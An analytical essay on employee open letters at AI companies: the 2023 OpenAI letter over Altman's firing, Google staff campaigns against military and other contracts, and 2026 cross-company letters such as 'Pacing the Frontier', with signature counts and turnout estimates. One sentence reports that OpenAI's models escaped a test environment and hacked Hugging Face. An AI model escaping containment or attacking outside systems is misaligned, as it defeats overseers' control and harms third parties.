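Within weeks, anonymous employees also told Business Insider that some staff had felt pressured to sign and that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. One of them, quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, said Altman was "not the best CEO, but millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. None of them said how the pressure worked, so it could have included a message from a manager or a joke from a friend.

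Someone writing online in 2025 recalled knowing a number of people who hadn't fully supported the letter but signed because of overwhelming pressure. The writer guessed that such people were a minority, but added that anyone who signed out of fear would be unlikely to admit it to a casual acquaintance. This account is secondhand and anonymous, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate even roughly how many such signers there were.

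Other employees described no pressure. One told Fortune (2023) that the mood on Monday was congenial, and added a heart emoji. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote under his own name that everyone at OpenAI was united and that "This is not a civil war." Boris Power, the head of applied research, posted that he had signed even though he would lose his visa if he resigned. Power's statement is the most informative because he could have used that risk as an excuse not to sign. Brown's is weaker evidence because he was arguing for the letter at the time and couldn't have known what 770 people privately thought.

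Directors also faced pressure. In a Wall Street Journal interview reported by Fortune (2023), Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had tried to pressure her into reversing the decision. This shows how hard people at the company were pushing to get Altman back, but lawyers pressure directors in many corporate disputes, and it doesn't mean that anyone pressured junior staff. The sworn testimony of Toner and Sutskever has the same limitation, because neither was an ordinary employee deciding whether to join teammates who had signed the letter.

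### The people who did not sign

There is no reliable public list of the 23 employees who had not signed by Monday night. The list of 702 signatories leaves out 68 employees, but if the totals are right, 45 of them must have signed later that day.

Gizmodo found six notable people missing from the list. Leike, Aschenbrenner and William Saunders were on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control future AI systems. The others were Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Andrej Karpathy. Gizmodo cautioned that the six might have signed a later version. It had also started with people who had since left the company, so its findings can't be used to estimate what share of the safety staff signed.

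At least one group of safety researchers seems to have signed later, or less often, than their colleagues. A paper from earlier in 2023 used one AI model to explain the inner workings of another, and nine of its authors still worked at OpenAI that November. Two of the nine were among the first 505 signers, and five were on the later list of 702. If the nine had been as likely to sign as everyone else, the chance of four or more being absent from the later list would have been about 0.5%. That figure overstates the evidence, since people noticed the paper because some of its authors were missing from the list.

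Those who didn't sign weren't necessarily on the board's side. Leike was not among the 702 signatories, but he had posted publicly on Monday that the board should resign. Aschenbrenner's objection was about who would replace the directors. He complained that the letter didn't call for an independent board. It did request two "independent" directors, so he presumably meant independent of Altman. WIRED described Taylor, one of the two people the staff suggested, as having close ties to Altman. Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, did sign.

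In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz argued that if the people who didn't sign were later frozen out, many others had probably signed to protect themselves, and the 95% figure "becomes meaningless". That goes too far. By the earlier formula, if 99% of supporters signed, support could have been below half only if more than 95% of opponents signed too. Pressure that strong is possible in a company of 770, but Aschenbrenner, the only person who held out and gave a first-hand account, was able to resist it. Mowshowitz is right that the percentage doesn't show whether support was 90% or 70%.

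### Why so many signed

There are five main explanations for why employees signed: they sincerely supported Altman, were angry about an unexplained decision, had money at stake, were coordinating a threat, or were afraid to stand out. The final number of signatures is consistent with all five. So are the slogan and the posts about unity, which devoted and nervous employees alike would have had reason to write.

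The order of events is better evidence of people's motives. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned before Microsoft offered everyone a job and before there was a letter to sign. They gave up a great deal without knowing whether anyone would follow, so their support for Altman, or their anger at the board, was probably real. Staff also posted the heart emojis before the job offer, but these are weaker evidence. Kwon was telling staff on Saturday evening that Altman would probably be back. Posting a heart risked little, and anyone who expected Altman to be their boss again by Monday had a practical reason to do it.

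Anger best explains the letter's text, most of which is about the directors' conduct and very little about Altman's merits. Anger also fits what happened afterwards. Albergotti (2023) quoted a senior employee who was glad to have Altman back but "still in the dark about a lot of things", and reported that some staff had started looking for jobs at competitors even after it was clear that he would return. People who had only wanted Altman back, or only wanted their shares to recover, would have had less reason to leave once they had won. The strongest test would have been for the board to publish some of its evidence on Monday and see whether people stopped signing, but it never did.

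Employees had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that they were selling shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, nobody had yet transferred the money, and the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Sohail put a typical equity package at $2 million over four years. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted solely for money. A former employee who had signed the letter called that a lie and recalled many Slack conversations about how the crisis would affect the share sale. The former employee also said that many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then", but thought the company would collapse if they didn't sign.

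The financial explanation for signing is puzzling because moving to Microsoft would probably have made the shares worthless. Microsoft's promise to match people's pay was only verbal, and at least one employee doubted that it would cover lost equity. Threatening to leave protected the shares only if the board gave in before employees left. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". So people with a lot of equity had to act together to protect it.

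Equity explains why employees wanted the letter to succeed, but it explains individual signatures well only among the early signers, whose names could still bring in others. Money can't explain why the 740th person signed, because her name made no difference to whether the board gave in and she would have been able to sell her shares either way. If researchers had the signing times and each person's equity, they could check whether people with more to lose signed sooner. The result would still be hard to interpret, because longtime employees had more equity and had also known Altman longer.

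The evidence for coordination is the contrast between Saturday and Monday. The reported deadline for mass resignations passed on Saturday with only a handful of departures, but by Monday morning about 500 people were threatening to leave. In between, Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, which made leaving much less risky, and the signers mentioned the offer in their letter. The assurance model predicts this change. But within a few hours of Microsoft's offer, the board also announced its final refusal and brought in an outsider as chief executive, which gave people new reasons to be angry. No one has published signing times precise enough to separate the effects of the two events.

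By the time 700 people had signed, the threat was about as credible as it would get. Some of those who signed later had just woken up, but fear of standing out would also have mattered most among them. A third of the staff had not signed when the letter had 500 signatures, but only about 32 people were left when it had 738.

The evidence suggests that most signers preferred Altman's return to what they thought would happen otherwise, but it doesn't show that most of them admired or trusted him. Some signed reluctantly under pressure. There is too much testimony to dismiss these cases, but it doesn't show whether there were 20 or 200 of them.

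### Staff power or the defeat of oversight

OpenAI's employees were free to quit, and they had good reason to threaten to do so together. The directors had removed a successful chief executive without telling staff why, and Sutskever's deposition suggests that they hadn't prepared well. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and he hadn't checked her claims with several of the people involved because it "didn't occur" to him. Employees couldn't have known any of this in 2023, but their suspicion that the board hadn't prepared well was largely correct.

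The staff also had little reason to think they were overruling a safety decision. Lightcap had ruled that out in his memo, and Shear told them on Monday that there had been no "specific disagreement on safety". Toner said in December that the issue was a lack of trust. At the 2026 trial, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune.

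The board also probably could not have made AI development safer by holding firm. If several hundred researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work at a company with no nonprofit board above it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press on the day of the letter that the firing might only shift the fast pace of commercialization out of OpenAI.

Critics of the letter point out that OpenAI had put a nonprofit in charge of its business so that the mission could come before money. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, noted that employees and investors had signed an agreement that the founding charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. Staff nevertheless quoted Toner's remark about destroying the company as proof that she was unfit. She may have been wrong to think that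 outcome was warranted at the time, but directors who could never consider it would have done little to protect the mission.

Honesty and safety are also less distinct than they sound, because directors who aren't in the office depend on the chief executive to tell them whether the company is following its safety procedures. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the DSB, OpenAI's internal board for reviewing the safety of new releases. Sutskever admitted under oath that his knowledge was secondhand, and that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. The accusation may have been unfounded, but if true, it gave a board concerned with safety a reason to act, even without any disagreement about how dangerous the model was.

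The letter also gave others more influence over who would oversee OpenAI. WIRED reported Nadella's testimony that he and his colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, although he described this as making suggestions. Platformer concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of employees had shown that they preferred a conventional startup with valuable shares to the slow, cautious organization the board could have recommitted to. That reads too much into the signatures, since nobody had offered staff a choice between the two. But whatever the signers believed, future directors could conclude from the episode that firing the chief executive might lead nearly the entire staff to leave.

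How much the letter damaged oversight depends largely on what employees would have done if they had known more. If 747 would still have signed after reading Sutskever's memo that weekend, no board could have removed Altman, however good its reasons. If a few hundred would have refused to sign, the directors lost mainly because they kept their evidence to themselves.

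## Staff campaigns against company policy at Google

Google's staff have campaigned against company policy repeatedly since 2018, so their campaigns can be compared with each other. OpenAI's staff letter was a single event and allows no such comparison within the company. Comparing campaigns at Google removes some of the differences found between employers, but Google grew a great deal over the period, the job market for engineers changed, and some demands would have been far more expensive to meet than others.

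| Campaign | Demand | Turnout | Names visible? | Management's response | Organizers and allies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage | 3,000 to 4,000 signatures, 4–5% of employees | Not in the published letter | Debated the authors in front of staff | Several employees resigned | Google did not renew the contract |
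| Dragonfly letter, 2018 | More say for staff over a secret, censored search engine for China | About 1,400 signatures, under 2% | Not at first; some staff signed a later letter publicly | Called the project exploratory | Some opponents resigned | Google canceled the project |
| Walkout, 2018 | Change how Google handles sexual harassment | About 20,000 people, under 13% of employees and contractors | No list, but colleagues could see who left | Expressed support | Two organizers alleged retaliation and left in 2019 | Google stopped forcing full-time employees into private arbitration |
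| Timnit Gebru letter, 2020 | Explain her departure and protect research integrity | About 2,700 employees, 2% | Many were | Said she had resigned | Google fired her co-lead | She did not return |
| Project Nimbus protests, 2021–24 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Just over 90 signatures at Google in 2021, under 0.1%; dozens at sit-ins in 2024 | Anonymous letter, public sit-ins | Called the police | Google fired about 50 people | The contract continued |
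| Military AI letter, 2026 | Refuse a deal for classified military use of Google's AI | About 1,000 signatures by May, under 1% | Not reported | Said it "proudly" works with the military | Several opponents resigned | Google signed the deal |

The shares are approximate, and the walkout's is the easiest to get wrong because contractors took part as well as employees. Google had about 80,000 employees, and Logic, a technology magazine, reported that contract and temporary workers made up more than half of its workforce, so the total was at least 160,000. Dividing the 20,000 who walked out by the number of employees alone gives 25%, which is too high. The shares for the later campaigns use a workforce of 140,000, which *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives for 2021.

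Even the walkout involved a much smaller share of the workforce than the letter at OpenAI did, yet in three of the six campaigns, all in 2018, staff got much of what they asked for.

### Why the Maven campaign succeeded

Boag and colleagues count 4,000 signatures on the Maven letter, while Belfield counts 3,000. The signers wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. In April 2018, executives debated some of the employees who had written the letter in front of staff, but this did little to calm people.

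A group of software engineers, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, then refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all the others. Google needed the air gap to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secure government contracts. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, and a week later it published principles ruling out AI for weapons.

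It is hard to say how much of this the letter achieved. Nine people who were difficult to replace may have had more leverage than 4,000 who had only signed it. But the signatures probably protected the nine, since firing them would have angered thousands of colleagues who supported the same cause.

The Maven contract was also small, at $9 million, although many people saw it as a trial run for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Boag and colleagues apply labor organizer Jane McAlevey's rule that "High concession costs require high power." By that rule, five percent of staff could win on Maven because Google had little money to lose by giving way. They might have failed if Google had already been earning billions from the Pentagon.

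Dragonfly, a Google search engine project, became public two months after staff won their campaign against Maven. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who called opposing one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and wanted a permanent say in such decisions. Google canceled the search engine but did not give staff that say, so each later campaign had to start again from nothing.

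### How Google's response hardened

In 2019, Google hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for helping employers keep unions out. It also fired several employees who had campaigned against its work for the US border agency, saying they had broken data security rules. According to OnLabor's *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power*, the acting head of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, later said Google had "arguably violated" the law in three of these cases.

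Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google fired her. Within three months, the company fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. About 4,300 outsiders signed a letter supporting Gebru, outnumbering the Google employees who signed, and the organizers of a leading AI ethics conference suspended Google's sponsorship. Outsiders could protest without risking their jobs, but neither researcher returned to Google.

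The campaign against Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, faced a further obstacle in the contract's terms. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that these barred the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google could not leave Nimbus early without breaking the contract, whereas it could let Maven lapse. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

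In April 2024, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people. The company said all of them had taken part in the disruption, while organizers said some had only been bystanders. If the organizers were right, just standing near a protest could get someone fired, which would discourage even people who had no intention of breaking any rules.

### The 2026 letter

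In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal when news of it leaked, and around a thousand had signed by early May. The agreement stated that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said the Pentagon was not obliged to respect those limits.

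Management had stronger reasons to hold firm than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had other suppliers if Google had refused. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products, so Google's executives could see what might happen if they refused too. Staff at one company could no longer keep AI out of classified work by themselves, which is why the organizers of the joint Google and OpenAI letter had tried to get both workforces to refuse together.

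Organizing inside the company had also become harder. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learned from the campaign against the project. The company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2018, staff had argued about Maven at length on internal message boards. In 2026, a Google DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal and that some had never heard of the letter.

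Laura Nolan is a critic of Google who left years ago, and the company may have had other reasons for closing these channels. But employers elsewhere have closed channels more abruptly. One organizer told Sum and colleagues that their company shut down Slack for several weeks after learning of union activity. Another became more comfortable supporting a union after seeing coworkers do so on Slack, and workers lose that kind of reassurance when a company closes its channels.

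### Why fewer people might sign

Layoffs raise the threshold for signing because they make losing a job worse. Suppose an engineer values signing a letter at 10 units and expects management to fire 50 of the signers at random. With N signers, her chance of being fired is 50/N. If she could find a similar job within weeks, being fired might be a loss of 200 units, and she will sign once there are more than 1,000 signers. If jobs are scarce and being fired would be a loss of 800 units, she will wait for more than 4,000, even though she objects to the contract just as much.

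Closing mailing lists raises the number of people who must sign before she knows of enough signers, though the number she needs to know about stays the same. If she needs to know of 4,000 signers but hears of only one in four, 16,000 people must sign first. A running count on the letter would solve this problem, but only for people who can find the letter.

The chance of winning matters too. An engineer who thought in 2018 that a letter might end a contract had a good reason to accept some risk to sign it. After Nimbus, she would have had less reason to expect her signature to achieve anything.

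Google may also have lost the people most willing to act first. Laura Nolan left over Maven, and the scientist Jack Poulson left over Dragonfly. In June 2026 a Google director resigned over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The research engineer Sofia Liguori held a one-person protest the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday to stop work. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In Granovetter's terms, her threshold was zero, and losing a few people like her can be enough to stall a letter.

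Fewer employees may also have objected. The share of staff who signed fell from 5%, using the larger Maven count, to about 0.7%. If 30% of staff opposed military work in both years, about one opponent in six signed in 2018 and one in 40 in 2026. The share would have fallen just as much if opponents were equally willing to sign in both years but had dropped from 30% of staff to about 4%. The second explanation seems less likely because some staff hadn't heard of the letter, but opposition could have fallen by a smaller amount. People who joined Google after it began selling more to governments may have minded less. The May count was also taken only days after the deal, so the final total may have been higher.

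Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of the BBC's interviews. Google replied that it had channels where staff could raise concerns safely and strict rules against retaliation. Liguori also said that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

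### What larger sets of cases add

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI staff had been winning because skilled researchers were scarce and because their employers had products that needed continuous upkeep and that the public could boycott.

Belfield also suggested that staff could act as a veto player, someone whose agreement is necessary for a change. In 2018, the government and Google's management apparently thought that only they needed to agree on military AI. Belfield expected staff influence to depend on whether researchers stayed scarce and united. The events of 2026 suggest that it also depended on whether the government could buy the same thing from another company.

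Boag and colleagues objected that Belfield used only a few famous cases, and that conditions shared by the whole industry can't explain why some campaigns win and others lose. His own examples support them. Staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote letters in 2018 about contracts connected with immigration enforcement. They worked in the same tight labor market as the Maven signers, but Belfield lists their campaigns among those that were not clearly successful.

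Boag and colleagues looked at 150 actions over ethical issues, of which 73 were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes. They took the cases from Collective Action in Tech (CAIT), an archive whose founders searched English-language news for words such as "employee" near words such as "petition" or "strike".

For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) ran a separate search of newspaper coverage of Google and Microsoft. From 11,859 articles, he and a colleague identified 153 actions, including lone resignations, lawsuits and collective protests. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, and Google's staff took more of them than Microsoft's. Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and write contracts that worker pressure can't cancel. Google's record fits that argument, but he notes that newspapers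 may have lost interest.

Campaigns that fail to change company policy can still lead to labor activism. For *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) built a dataset of activism by professionals such as software engineers, separating protests over social issues from those over pay and conditions. Using regression analysis, they found that social activism at a company made labor activism there more likely six months to a year later. They think that protesting together builds solidarity and creates conflict with management, and that some employees then turn to unions. An earlier version covering 2017 to 2022, *Tech Worker Organizing* (Tan et al., 2023), argued that the shift from social to labor activism came from the networks and skills workers had built up, not from the industry's downturn.

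Google staff announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, a month after Gebru's departure and after more than two years of protests. Communications of the ACM described the union as growing out of concern that Google was not living up to its social values. The union represents only those who join and cannot negotiate a contract for all staff.

However, press coverage could explain some of this pattern. CAIT lists the journal that published Tan and colleagues' paper among those whose articles used its archive as a primary source. Reporters are more likely to notice a small union drive at a company if a protest there made news a few months earlier. A drive at a company nobody writes about may never enter the data. Bad management could also cause both kinds of protest, with one kind taking longer to organize.

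Relying on press reports also distorts estimates of how often staff letters succeed. Suppose staff at various companies write 100 letters and 10 succeed. If newspapers cover all 10 successes but only 30 of the 90 failures, a researcher who relies on that coverage will put the success rate at 25% instead of 10%. Letters that management quietly accepts may be missing too, because nobody has a reason to leak them.

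Sum and colleagues' interviews partly avoid this problem. Organizers at 28 workplaces described how layoffs, buyouts and company sales had ended campaigns, which is useful evidence about how employers respond.

### Colleagues who disagreed

None of these studies measured whether Google's campaigners put pressure on their colleagues. Most employees never signed, so pressure across the company was probably weaker than at OpenAI, but it could have been strong within particular teams.

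Some staff openly disagreed with the campaigners. In November 2018, about 500 employees signed an internal letter urging Google to keep trying to bring search back to China, according to press reports at the time. That was roughly a third as many as had signed the August letter raising concerns about Dragonfly. Hundreds of people were willing to oppose a popular campaign in front of their colleagues, although siding with management made this safer. The number of signatures doesn't show how many others agreed with them but kept quiet.

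Employees who favored defense work appear much less often than opponents in accounts of the Maven campaign. They may have feared colleagues' disapproval, but they also had little reason to organize while Google was doing what they wanted, and reporters looking for a staff revolt would have had little reason to interview them. Once Google gave up the contract, they had a reason to protest. If many cared strongly and felt free to speak, some should have done so then, but no counter-campaign on the scale of the original letter became public.

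A few employees said Google had punished them for unpopular views. Abdalla's examples include Kevin Cernekee, an engineer who told the press that the company had fired him for expressing conservative beliefs. Google disputed this and said he had broken company rules. Even if Cernekee was right, his case would show pressure from an employer, not mistreatment by people collecting signatures.

Ordinary organizing methods can create pressure without anyone intending it. Boag and colleagues describe "structure tests", in which organizers ask everyone to take a small action, such as signing a petition or wearing a sticker, and then check which teams have low participation. Sum and colleagues describe "workplace mapping", in which organizers record how strongly each coworker supports a campaign. One of their interviewees defended the practice as essential but admitted it can feel intrusive. Organizers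 use both methods to find out where they need to do more persuading, but an employee who doesn't want to take part may mainly notice that organizers are tracking them.

Abdalla, who consulted eight current and former employees of large technology companies, argues that it is useful for activists inside a company to make colleagues who support the company's harmful practices censor themselves. He recommends this tactic but does not show that anyone at Google used it. If activists there did, the campaign would look more popular than it was, and organizers would find it harder to learn what their colleagues thought.

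Appeals to conscience are better documented. Alex Turner, a research scientist who spent two months trying to stop the Pentagon deal, published a long account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in July 2026. Turner criticizes senior people for failing to keep their ethical promises, and one heading is "How can a pledge-signer remain at gdm?" Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" in her resignation letter. Colleagues who support the contract could reasonably read either text as a judgment on their character. But both writers were leaving or had already left, so neither had much power over the people who stayed.

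A secret ballot could soon reveal more about opinion inside Google. On November 12, 2026, two unions asked a UK government body to order a vote on recognizing them at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 staff are eligible according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), or 1,200 according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Google said it had listened both to staff who want a union and to those opposed.

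The organizers Steinhorn interviewed have stayed anonymous, partly to imitate a Serbian student movement that had no public leaders. They want a contract that lets employees refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on systems that automate killing. Such a contract would give individual engineers the protection that the Group of Nine had because they were hard to replace.

The ballot will not directly measure opposition to military work. An engineer might vote for the union because she worries about layoffs, or against it because she dislikes unions, whatever she thinks of the Pentagon contract. But neither her manager nor her teammates will know how she voted, and no staff letter at Google has kept its signers' identities secret with the same certainty.

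## Letters with verified or anonymous signatures

Organizers of several recent open letters have let staff choose whether to give their names. Unlike a secret ballot, this option hides only some of the people who signed, and readers can often guess who didn't sign. The share of signers who chose anonymity is only a rough guide to how risky staff thought signing was, because the most frightened people may not sign at all.

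### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use its AI models for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to refuse the same demands.

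The organizers checked where each signer worked, let people withhold their names, and promised to delete anonymous signers' personal data afterwards. Deletion protects signers if someone later hacks the organizers or a court orders them to hand over their files, but it doesn't erase records held elsewhere. For example, if an engineer proves where she works by answering a message sent to her work email, her employer's server may keep a copy. The organizers work at neither company, so her managers have no power over them, but she has to trust people she may know nothing about.

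The letter grew quickly. Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on a Thursday evening. Engadget soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By March 10 there were nearly 900, according to Nolan, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cited a report in The Atlantic that nearly 100 came from OpenAI. That was about 1% of OpenAI's staff, based on Axios's estimate of just under 10,000 employees. The 800 or so from Google were about 0.4% of its parent company's workforce.

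About half the signers had given their names when Engadget counted. The organizers said they wanted to show staff where others stood, which anonymous signatures did only partly. An engineer at Google could learn from the count that hundreds of colleagues agreed with her, but not whether any of them were on her team. If she would refuse to work on a military contract only if two particular teammates also refused, she still had to ask them. The count was more useful between companies, because OpenAI staff only needed to know that many Google employees objected to the Pentagon's terms, not which ones.

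The Pentagon was negotiating with executives, and the views of a rival company's staff are weak evidence of what its executives will accept.

### OpenAI's deal and the court brief

On the Friday after that first count, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He also said it was working on its own Pentagon contract with the same safeguards, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. The signers had asked both companies to "continue to refuse", but within days OpenAI reached a deal, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had seemingly agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected.

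On Friday morning, an OpenAI employee who had signed the letter appeared to agree with her chief executive. After the deal, her colleagues could read the same signature as a protest against his contract. Anonymity protects signers against this kind of change as well as against risks they know about when they sign. Hvylya places the letter after the deal, which can't be right because signatures had already been counted on Thursday. Some of OpenAI's later signers probably did sign after hearing about the deal, though, and those who did took a greater risk than the first 40.

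Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned. She said spying on Americans without a judge's approval and letting weapons kill without a human's permission were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got."

More than 100 people working on AI at Google also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Dean had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position, so he was one of the senior people most likely to listen.

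In March, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's "supply-chain risk" label, according to Nolan. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness.

Thirty people is far fewer than 900, but a judge has little reason to care how many engineers agree with a legal argument. It matters more that people who know the industry and work for Anthropic's competitors are willing to make it. An anonymous signature would have added almost nothing. Signing was also less risky for Dean than for most of his colleagues, because punishing its own chief scientist would embarrass Google.

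### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second cross-company letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The signers wanted the US government's help because, they wrote, companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the campaign, according to Allwork.Space (2026).

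The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but some news outlets overstated their demand. ABC7, for example, ran the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). An employee deciding whether to sign a letter has to consider how news outlets will report it as well as what it says.

Signers had to prove where they worked, but the organizers could publish a different name from the one they had checked. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon is listed under that name. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he had signed with his real name and the organizers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

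The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recorded 1,324 on August 2, and Fortune (2026) was still reporting more than 1,300 in September. So about 86% of those who had signed by August 2 did so by the end of the first day. Many probably signed before the letter was public, since Bloomberg had already reported that it was circulating. A public running count can't have influenced those people, though the organizers or their friends may have told them who else was signing.

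A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The anonymous entries still give an employer, so readers can compare companies.

| Company | Signatures | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

Google's signers were the most likely to hide their names. This might reflect fear of management, since OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies and Google had not. But Meta had one of the lowest anonymous shares, even though it hadn't endorsed the letter either and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day of publication that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". If staff hid their names mainly to avoid displeasing management, Meta's share should have been one of the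 highest. Meta's share is imprecise, however, because it had only 62 signers. Cautious people there may also have declined to sign even anonymously, which would leave a small but unusually bold group.

### How large a share of each company signed

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's had signed by that evening. He counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name and took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

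LinkedIn's employee counts are based on people's own profiles, so they include some people who have left but not updated their profiles, and omit employees who have no profile. Searching the page for a company's name could also count a signer twice if her job title repeats the name. These errors are probably too small to change the order of the companies. Anthropic would still be well ahead of OpenAI even if LinkedIn had missed half of Anthropic's staff and none of OpenAI's.

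The figure for Google is less reliable. Trask divided 199 signatures by 10,219 employees, which Mowshowitz took to be the size of DeepMind, but the signers include software engineers from other parts of Google and a security chief from its cloud business. Dividing by the headcount of Google's parent company instead gives about 0.1%. The share of DeepMind staff who signed is below 1.9%, but most Google signers gave no division, so the list doesn't show how far below.

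The 394 OpenAI signers that Korbak and colleagues later counted would be 3.8% of the company's workforce on Trask's figure.

### When the chief executive signs too

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Its front page displays 20 signatories, mostly executives and well-known researchers, and visitors have to click to see the rest. Altman wasn't on the first day's list, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

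So for most of the signers, the letter was not part of a dispute with their employer, and their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would oppose management in one. They might have signed to please their bosses, or because they took Amodei's signature as a sign that the letter was sensible.

The low turnout for the 2026 letter is some evidence against strong pressure to sign. About nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed it, even though their chief executive had. In 2023, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter that their managers supported. A determined effort to get every Anthropic employee's name would surely have collected more signatures. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, and some junior staff may not have heard about the letter in time.

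The anonymous signatures are better evidence of agreement than the named ones, because an employee can't get credit from her boss for signing unless he sees her name. The 128 anonymous signers at Anthropic gave up that credit, so they probably agreed with the letter, unless a colleague had asked them to sign and they wanted to be able to say truthfully that they had. When management opposes a letter, a named signature is better evidence of agreement because it exposes the signer to punishment.

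Robert O'Callahan, a senior engineer at Google, signed under his own name. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he agreed with the statement and believed that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He was answering critics who suspected the signers of hyping their products or wanting regulation that would shut out competitors. He can speak for his own motives and perhaps those of his friends, but people who signed for other reasons would have been unlikely to tell him.

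Executives who sign face a different objection. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. The signers answered that a company that stops alone only falls behind.

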